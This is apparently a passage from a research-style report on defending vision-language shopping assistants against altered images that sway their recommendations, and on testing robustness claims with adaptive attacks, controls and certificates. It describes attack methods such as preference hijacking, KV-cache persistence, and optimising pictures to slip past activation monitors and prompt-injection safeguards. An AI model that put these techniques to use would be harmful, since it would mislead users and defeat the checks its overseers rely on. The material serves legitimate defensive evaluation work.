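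Defences usually make a model perform worse on unaltered pictures. An earlier method, FARE, trains the encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same vectors as the original. On Qwen2.5-VL, it reduced accuracy on general questions about unaltered pictures from 84.3% to 73.8%. Accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 79.3% to 65.1%, perhaps because an encoder that ignores faint patterns also misses small print.

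Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, largely avoided this loss with direct preference optimisation, the method that Lan and colleagues had turned into an attack. For each training picture x, they made an attacked copy x′ and had the model describe both. The description of x became the preferred answer and the description of x′ the rejected one, so nobody had to label the pictures. If "rise" means the increase in an answer's log-probability compared with the original model, the loss is:

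loss = −log σ( β × rise(preferred answer, given x) − β × rise(rejected answer, given x′) )

This teaches the model to keep its good descriptions of clean pictures and avoid its bad descriptions of attacked ones. It doesn't directly teach the model how to describe an attacked picture, so Liu and colleagues added a second term that rewards the preferred answer when the model receives x′. To save computing time, they trained the encoder with a very small language model and then moved the encoder into LLaVA-1.5.

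With the new encoder, LLaVA's accuracy on general questions about unaltered pictures fell only from 74.5% to 73.6%. Under attack at 4/255, the original model got none of these questions right, while the version with the new encoder got 37.6%. The best of seven older methods reached 26.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the new method kept accuracy on unaltered pictures at 84.1% and reached 48.5% under attack, compared with 34.7% for FARE. Results were similar on InternVL3.5, another open model from 2025. In these tests, the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures has almost disappeared, but an attack can still cut accuracy roughly in half.

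One of their tests resembles preference hijacking. The attacker altered 20 pictures to make LLaVA write "The pizza on the table is very bad." The attack succeeded on all 20 with the original encoder and on none with the new one. Four other target sentences gave the same result. No successes in 100 attempts against the new encoder is strong evidence that the true success rate of such attacks is below about 3%.

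Lan and colleagues' attack is a harder test in two ways. It counts criticism of the pizza in any wording as a success, while Liu and colleagues' attack required the target wording. Liu and colleagues also used a budget of 4/255, at which the altered city picture had little effect even on an undefended LLaVA. Running the preference attack at 16/255 against the new encoder would show much more clearly whether this training protects opinions.

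### Checking the reply

Companies already filter replies for hateful, dangerous or otherwise harmful content. Lan and colleagues argue, without testing it, that these filters would miss most hijacked opinions. A hijacked assistant might say that Lake A is quiet but dull and that its car park spoils the view, but an honest assistant might write the same about a dull lake. A filter that receives only the reply cannot tell the two apart, and blocking every unfavourable review would make the assistant useless for comparing lakes.

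Some of their examples would be easier to catch. One reply about the city contains an obscenity, which a simple word filter would find. An attacker could probably avoid the filter by training the picture on politer sample answers.

A better check would use the picture too. The company could ask the same question about the original upload and a compressed copy, then flag the reply if the verdicts differ. Compression at quality 80 changed many of the answers about the altered city picture, so this check might have caught that attack. The check would roughly double the computation needed, and a picture trained to survive compression could pass it.

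### Reading the model's internal activity

Bissenali and colleagues tested a detector that runs before the model replies. It measures how far the model's activity lies along a known steering vector, such as the one for flattery, and raises an alarm if the value is outside the normal range. They set this range so that 5% of inputs with untrained frames caused false alarms. When the detector used a frame's own vector, it caught the frame on 91% to 100% of 96 prompts. A frame of random noise caused an alarm at most 7% of the time, so the detector was responding to the steering and not just to an unusual border.

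A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for most uses. If one picture in 10,000 carried a trained frame, the detector would probably catch it, but it would also flag about 500 pictures without one. The company also has to know which vectors to monitor. Detectors for related traits often worked too, because their vectors overlap, but a detector for a randomly chosen direction was much weaker.

Activity along the refusal vector normally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. With the frame that weakens refusals in place, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A safeguard that relied on this signal would therefore fail when someone used the frame to attack it.

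The company could also correct the activity instead of raising an alarm. Holding activity along the "evil" vector at its normal level removed nearly all of that frame's effect, and the same technique worked on a frame that made the model refuse ordinary questions. That frame cut accuracy from 65.6% to 4.2%, and the correction restored it to 57.8%. With no trained frame, the correction barely changed accuracy, leaving it at 65.4%. Correcting opinions would be riskier. Holding a flattery vector at its normal level might be harmless, but doing the same with a vector for unfavourable judgement could stop the model from criticising a lake that really is dirty.

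As part of its safeguards for GPT-5.6, OpenAI already uses classifiers that read internal activity to help detect cyber abuse. This suggests that such monitoring is practical in a large commercial service, although detecting a biased hotel review is a different task.

### What developers' own figures measure

The robustness figures that developers publicise concern prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will process, such as hidden text on a web page. These figures have improved quickly. Anthropic tested browser agents against an automated attacker that adapted to the model and had 100 attempts in each environment. For Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser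 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Attack success depends heavily on how the model is being used and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes few failures when attacks came directly through the chat, but more when they came through tools and outside content.

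A model that resists planted commands can still misperceive a picture. In the August test by Jia and colleagues, altered photographs made Claude Opus 5 give the attacker's description 75.6% of the time.

### Safeguards around the model

Even if a model can't reliably resist altered pictures, the system around it can limit the harm. Zhang and colleagues suggest encouraging assistants to spell out their reasoning, though they didn't test this as a defence. For example, a swimmer could ask what a photograph shows before asking where to swim. If the assistant described green scum on water that looked clear, the swimmer would know not to trust its recommendation.

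This check depends on a person who can see the picture. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, letting commercial models reason first barely changed how often they misdescribed altered photographs, so a description by itself probably wouldn't correct the model. When an agent shops alone, nobody is there to notice a mismatch between the description and the picture. A second model could compare them, but the same pattern might mislead both models. The descriptions also make replies longer.

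Text can reveal that a model has misperceived a picture, provided the attacker doesn't also control the text. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a New York Times article about the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki so that it matched a photograph of Elon Musk. Five of six models misidentified the article's subject as Musk in every attempt, although the headline named Ahn. If an assistant had received the article as ordinary text, pixel changes couldn't have affected the name. For a lake, the assistant could look up official water-quality reports by the lake's name instead of searching with the photograph. This would take longer, and some lakes will have no such reports.

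Image provenance, a verifiable record of where a picture came from, would reveal whether the picture had been altered. A camera could attach a digital signature calculated from the pixels, and changing any pixel would invalidate it. Since websites routinely resize and crop pictures, researchers have also developed cryptographic proofs that a picture has undergone only permitted edits. Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothetical solution. An assistant that rejected unsigned pictures today would have few left to use, and a valid signature wouldn't show whether the photographer had waited for flattering light or left a car park out of the frame.

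Limiting what an agent can buy without asking would reduce the money lost to a bad choice, but wouldn't make the choice any better. A user could require the agent to ask for approval above a certain price and show the alternatives. Ordinary software could also compare prices and ratings as numbers. On Seip and Hein's mock booking site, this check could have flagged any booking where another room was both cheaper and better rated. It wouldn't have helped in their clothes shop, which showed no prices. Approving purchases also uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and users who must approve every small purchase may stop reading the requests.

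### Will the models themselves become robust?

Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable in the near future. They point out that a basic attack from ten years ago still works, and that researchers have repeatedly broken new defences soon after publication. One group defeated ten methods for detecting altered pictures, another defeated seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference, and a third defeated all thirteen of the defences from 2018 to 2020 that it examined. Among the defences that survive, adversarial training takes a lot of computation for large models and tends to lower accuracy on clean pictures, while methods with mathematical guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, usually cover only very small changes.

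They also argue that blocking most attempts isn't enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, so this formula exaggerates the attacker's advantage. At 17.8% per attempt, it gives a success rate of 98% against Claude Opus 4.6 after 20 tries, but the measured rate was still below 80% after 200. Some situations evidently resist repeated attacks, but repeated attempts clearly raise the overall chance of success.

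Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. Their encoder lost almost no accuracy on clean pictures, and they reduced the expense by training it with a small language model before moving it to a larger one. These results answer much of the usual case against adversarial training. The rapid progress on prompt injection is also encouraging because, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

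Zhang and colleagues still have the stronger case for now. Liu and colleagues' encoder was trained for changes of 2/255, and LLaVA's accuracy on general questions fell from 52.3% with changes of that size to 37.6% at 4/255. The pictures that mislead commercial assistants usually contain changes of 8/255 or 16/255. However, developers have less reason than before to leave their image encoders untrained against attack, because the main objection used to be that this training would give every ordinary user worse answers.

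## What would show that preferences hold under attack

Suppose a developer retrains its image encoder and then states that altered photographs can no longer sway its shopping assistant. A good test would use the two watches from Zhang and colleagues' study, a $440 Casio G-Shock and a $50 watch that models preferred after its photograph was altered. Rerunning the test with the same altered photograph would prove little, because the developer may have fixed that one failure and left many others.

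### Stating the claim

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend starting with a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For the watches, the claim might be:

Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two watches to buy for everyday use, and it tends to recommend the G-Shock. That preference would hold under attack if no change of up to 8/255 per pixel to the photograph of the cheaper watch could move the probability of that recommendation by more than five percentage points, even if the attacker knew the model's parameters and all its defences.

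Secrets leak, so Carlini and colleagues accept a defence that depends on one only if the developer can easily replace it and nobody can work it out from the system's answers. Random noise drawn afresh for each picture meets both conditions, but the identity of the image encoder doesn't, because a developer can't swap encoders every time somebody guesses the right one.

A seller might still get the cheap watch recommended by rewriting its title. The claim covers only pixels, so this wouldn't refute it, but it would show that the claim is too narrow to protect shoppers. The 8/255 limit is also artificial, since a real seller can make larger changes if buyers don't mind them. Carlini and colleagues defend such limits as a minimum test, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

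The tester should write all this down before seeing any results, along with some changes that ought to alter the answer, such as a cracked glass or a budget of $100.

### Measuring the assistant before attacking it

The tester next asks the question many times with the original photographs, in both orders, in several wordings and in several tasks, such as a chat and a gift guide. Because the task alone can shift the answer, the tester has to compare each result under attack with the result from the original photographs in the same task.

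Measuring p takes many repeats. Trhlik and colleagues repeated each comparison only 20 times per context, which was enough because they pooled the results over many pairs of countries. For a single pair of watches with p near 80%, even 300 repeats with each photograph leave a margin of error of about six points either way on the difference, which is more than the five points in the claim. About 3,000 repeats with each would reduce the margin to two points. With an open model, the tester can avoid most of this work by reading the probabilities directly.

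The baseline also has to come from these particular watches. In Seip and Hein's mock clothes shop, the average of about 20% with unaltered pictures looked like random choice among five products, but agents consistently favoured some products and passed over others.

### Controls

If the altered photograph changes the recommendation, the tester needs to know whether random changes of the same size would have done the same. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random noise patterns on each picture. The noise should match the attack in overall size as well as in the most it can change any pixel value. An optimised pattern often pushes most values to that limit, whereas noise spread evenly between −8 and +8 brightness steps has only about 58% of the overall size of a pattern that moves every value by 8. Randomly moving each value up or down by the full 8 gives a fairer comparison.

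Random noise lacks the structure of an optimised pattern, so the tester also needs the control suggested earlier for the "fake news" photographs, a picture optimised towards something irrelevant. If that picture also makes the assistant drop the G-Shock, the resemblance to a Rolex may not be the cause.

To see how far the recommendation can move at all, the tester can leave the photographs unaltered and openly instruct the assistant, in the system prompt, to favour the cheaper watch. If even this barely changes the answer, the tester can conclude little about the picture from its small effect. The instruction doesn't set a strict upper limit, though, because the altered pictures made by Lan and colleagues often changed the recommendation more.

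### Why passing known attacks proves little

As the previous section noted, researchers have repeatedly broken new defences against altered pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains one common reason. The standard attack follows the gradient to find harmful pictures. A defence can block this search by making the gradient useless, for example with rounding, randomness or a very long chain of calculations, but the harmful pictures still exist.

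The seven broken defences from the 2018 conference all relied on this effect. Athalye and colleagues replaced the troublesome step with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness, and so broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two defences they examined used adversarial training, and the stronger one still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly.

Researchers were slow to learn this lesson. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) covers the thirteen later defences, all of which already came with a robustness evaluation. The paper says that its results were not selected according to how the attacks turned out. It concludes that nobody can credit a technique with robustness until it has survived a strong adaptive attack, but not that the underlying techniques are worthless.

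Defences for language models have repeated this mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined twelve defences against hostile text. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests, which typically used a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated search. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who found a successful attack for every scenario they tried, although the fixed list had worked in none.

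That study used text. Nasr and colleagues note that skilled people still outperform automated methods at finding hostile text, but that simple automated methods break image defences far more reliably than people can. A test of the watch photographs therefore mainly needs a good optimiser, and a test that includes the product descriptions also needs skilled people.

If a developer reports only that its assistant resists last year's attacks, this record is good reason to expect that an attacker who studies the defence will do much better. Some defences may still hold, as adversarial training did in 2018, though it gave only modest robustness.

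### Checking that the attack was a serious one

An adaptive attack is designed against the whole system, including any cleaning of the photographs. Seip and Hein found that JPEG compression made their shopping attack much less successful, but that including compression in the optimisation recovered much of the loss.

A small omission in how an attack is built can make an agent look more robust than it is. When Seip and Hein left the agent's earlier steps out of the optimisation, their attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL fell from 98.6% to 80.7% when the agent wrote down a thought, and from 86% to 60% when it didn't.

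Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a weak attack:

- It doesn't succeed more often when the budget grows.
- It fails even with no limit on the changes, when an attacker could simply replace the cheap watch with a Rolex.
- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attacker without the model's parameters does better than one who has them.
- Random noise finds failures that the optimiser missed.

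If any of these appears, a low success rate probably reflects a fault in the attack. Another useful check is to double the number of rounds. If the attack keeps improving, it was stopped too early.

The tester should also count an attack as successful on a photograph if any of the methods tried works on it. Suppose three methods each succeed on a different ten of 100 photographs. The relevant success rate is 30%, rather than the 10% for the best single method, because a seller can use whichever method works on their own photograph.

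### Asking what the model sees

A model that reverses its recommendation may now value the watches differently, or it may have mistaken one for a Rolex. To find out which, the tester opens a fresh conversation, where the model has no earlier verdict to justify, and asks for the brand, condition and likely price of each watch without mentioning a purchase.

The tester can then give a copy of the model these written descriptions without the pictures and ask it to choose. The table shows how often the model might recommend the cheap watch in two invented cases.

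| What the model receives | Mostly perception | Mostly something else |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 10% | 10% |
| Photographs, one of them altered | 90% | 90% |
| Descriptions of the original photographs | 12% | 12% |
| Descriptions written with the altered photograph | 80% | 15% |

In the first case, the descriptions alone reproduce 68 of the 80 points by which the altered photograph moved the recommendation, so most of the effect comes from what the model perceives in the photograph. In the second case, they reproduce only three points. The model may be judging the same facts differently, ignoring some of them or following a hidden instruction. It may also be responding to something its description left out, such as a vaguely luxurious look, so this result is weaker evidence that the model's valuation changed than the first is that its perception changed.

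A second test is to change the shopper's purpose. Someone who wants a watch that won't attract thieves should avoid a Rolex. If the model has mistaken the cheap watch for a Rolex, the altered photograph should now make it less likely to recommend that watch. If the photograph makes the model favour the watch regardless of what brand it thinks it is, the recommendation should stay the same. The tester could also replace the altered photograph with a genuine one of a Rolex. If the alteration changes only what the model perceives, the model should give much the same answers about both photographs over a wide range of questions.

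The cause doesn't affect whether the assistant passed, but it helps the developer to decide what to repair.

### Purchases, later questions and other products

So far the tester has only asked for opinions. The next step is to let the assistant shop for a watch and check which one it puts in the basket. Seip and Hein ran shopping experiments that are a good model for this. They showed each altered picture five times in every position on the page, under each of five system prompts.

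They also used one set of rivals to select the best version of each picture and another to measure its success. A tester who picks the best of many versions, such as 1,000 altered photographs, should measure it again in fresh trials before reporting how well it works, because its first score was probably partly luck.

Tests also need to cover questions asked later in the conversation, because an altered picture can have a delayed effect. Deleting the picture may not remove that effect, because the model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In an example from *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026), Qwen3-VL first answered a question about where the fortress in an altered photograph was. The researchers then masked the photograph so that the model could no longer draw on it directly. The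 model gave sensible advice about used cars and exercise, but later told the user to buy GameStop shares immediately.

A tester can separate the possible routes by asking the later question in three versions of the conversation. In the first, the picture stays available. In the second, the software masks the picture but keeps the cache. In the third, the software discards the cache and reprocesses the written conversation without the picture. If the bad advice disappears only in the third version, it came from the cache. If it still appears in the third version, the earlier replies are influencing the later one.

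The tester also needs to try other photographs of the same watches, other watches and other kinds of product. A developer can train an assistant to recognise one famous pair of watches, and success with that pair would then not show that its preferences hold for headphones.

### How much zero failures can prove

Suppose the tester makes 300 attacks on the retrained assistant and none reverses the recommendation. If each attack succeeds with probability r, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

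r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of such attacks succeed. That sounds reassuring, but repeated attempts add up, as in the earlier example of a defence that stops 95% of them. At a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. To keep this chance below 5%, the success rate of each attempt would have to be below about 0.05%, and the tester would need about 5,800 attacks without a success to show it.

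Real attempts are seldom independent. A 1% average might mean that every watch has a 1% chance of a reversal, or that the attack always works on one watch in a hundred and never on the others. In the second case, one seller succeeds on the first attempt, while the other 99 fail however often they retry. Both cases produce the same average, so the tester should also report results for each product.

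The test is also weaker when trials depend on one another. The 300 attacks might be 30 altered photographs tried ten times each. If each photograph either always works or never does, the tester has only 30 separate results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

The bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. A bound measured with random noise therefore doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

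### Proving that no such picture exists

Even a thorough search that finds no harmful picture doesn't prove that none exists. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that there is none within a stated distance of the original picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a way to get this guarantee for almost any image classifier, however large, by changing how it classifies images.

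For the watches, the software makes many copies of the photograph and adds fresh random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with spread σ, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The assistant chooses a watch for every copy, and the software reports the majority choice. An attacker who changes the original photograph slightly also changes each noisy copy only slightly. The distributions of noisy copies before and after the attack overlap so much that the vote can't change by much, even if the model is erratic on single pictures.

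Suppose the G-Shock wins a share p of the votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that after a change of length d, its share is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

Φ is the same function as in the Thurstonian model, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The length d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The G-Shock keeps its majority as long as this share stays above one half, which holds for every change shorter than

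R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.32. The software can only estimate p from a finite number of copies, so it uses a lower bound on p, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

The guarantee covers any cause. Within that radius, no pattern can reverse the majority by changing what the model perceives, what it attends to or how it values what it sees. Unfortunately, the radius is tiny compared with the attacks. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values. If an attacker moves every one by 8/255, the length of the change is

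(8/255) × √338,688 ≈ 18

which is 57 times the certified radius. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of length 0.32 would move each value by about a seventh of one brightness step, less than an ordinary image file can record. Alternatively, the attacker could move about 100 of the 338,688 values by 8 steps each.

More noise would enlarge the radius but make the watches harder for the assistant to recognise. To certify a radius of 18 with 90% agreement, σ would have to be about 14 times the full range from black to white, and the watches would no longer be visible. Cohen and colleagues' results on ordinary photographs show the same trade-off at much smaller radii. For a radius of 0.5, their best classifier was provably right on 49% of pictures and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

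The assistant may well be safe from harmful pictures at distances beyond 0.32, but the certificate can't show it. Cohen and colleagues proved that a larger guarantee would need information about the model other than how it votes under this noise.

A guarantee that the G-Shock keeps its majority is also weaker than the developer's claim, because the watch's share of the votes could still fall from 90% to 51%. If the tester wants the share to stay above 85%, the same formula gives a radius of only 0.06.

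### Certificates for models that answer in words

Lan and colleagues doubted that certificates would help against their attack, partly because they assume a short list of possible answers and small changes to the picture. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) largely deal with the first objection. They use a second model to group replies that mean the same thing, and count votes for each group. "Get the Casio" and "I'd choose the G-Shock" would count as the same vote.

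The second model makes mistakes, so they derived a correction for two-way choices. If it mislabels a share e of the replies in either direction and assigns a share q to the G-Shock, the true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is about 0.94. If e is unknown, using q in place of p is safe as long as q is above 0.5 and e is below 0.5. For the watches, the developer can avoid most of this difficulty by making the assistant answer "left" or "right", since a free-form review is much harder to sort into two groups.

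Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, an open model, to see whether it would keep refusing harmful requests when an attacker altered the picture. Cohen and colleagues had used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which would be very slow with a language model. With only 100 copies, Seferis and colleagues got about half the radius that 10,000 would give. On four data-centre graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. Computing time is now less of an obstacle than it was, at least for occasional important purchases.

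The second objection still stands, because the average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. The method also doesn't yet cover changes to the text, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a seller edits both the photograph and the description. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) studies certificates for mixed kinds of change, which a whole product listing would need. Each certificate also covers only one picture with one question, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, a proof about the pictures in a test set doesn't extend to new pictures.

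### Looking inside the model

Nobody can test every product and question, so it would help to know why the assistant chooses as it does. Suppose researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked how much it favoured each watch. If the same direction predicted the assistant's choices in chats, gift guides and purchases, and strengthening or weakening activity along it changed those choices as expected, the researchers would have a reason to expect similar behaviour in untested tasks.

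Such a direction could also help the tester find where in the model an attack takes effect. If the altered photograph changed the model's recommendation but not its activity along this direction, the attack would be acting at a later stage or by another route. If the activity changed too, the tester could check an earlier stage, where the model may have misidentified the watch.

Part of this already exists. As described earlier, Mazeika and colleagues could recover much of a model's ranking from its internal activity, and Bissenali and colleagues removed most of a picture frame's effect by holding activity steady along one direction. But neither experiment tested whether a model's preference between two products has a stable internal form under attack, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. If different contexts activate different parts of what the model has learned, as Trhlik and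 colleagues argue, a direction found with a bare question might have little effect when the assistant writes a gift guide.

Even a perfectly stable preference wouldn't protect the shopper, because the Rolex trick relies on one. Seip and Hein's attack on attention shows another way to bypass a stable preference, since a stable ranking of watches helps little if the assistant hardly considers the G-Shock.

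An attacker who knows which direction the developer is monitoring can also optimise the photograph to change the recommendation while keeping activity along that direction normal. Muse Glimmer uses 6,656 numbers for each token, so holding one direction fixed leaves the attacker 6,655 others. The attack might become harder or need a larger budget, but only an adaptive test would show by how much. Internal evidence is therefore most useful for explaining the results of attacks and deciding what to attack next.

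### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choices without an attack, across wordings, orders and tasks | How much the recommendation varies in ordinary use | How far an attacker could move it |
| Random noise of equal size | Accidental changes of this size rarely matter | Rare patterns that a deliberate search would find |
| Known attacks, used unchanged | These particular attacks no longer work | Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence |
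| Adaptive attacks that pass the checks for weakness | Capable attackers failed within the stated access and budget | Better attacks, larger budgets and repeated attempts beyond those tested |
| Separate descriptions and changed purposes | Whether misperception explains a changed recommendation | Visual cues missing from the descriptions, and mixed causes |
| Purchases, later questions and new products | The result carries over from stated opinions to realistic use | Products and conversations unlike those in the sample |
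| A smoothing certificate | No pixel change within the radius can reverse the majority choice for one picture and question | Larger changes, edited text and every other picture |
| A stable internal representation that affects choices | Why choices agree across tasks, and where an attack takes effect | Misperception, other routes to the choice and attacks that avoid the monitored activity |
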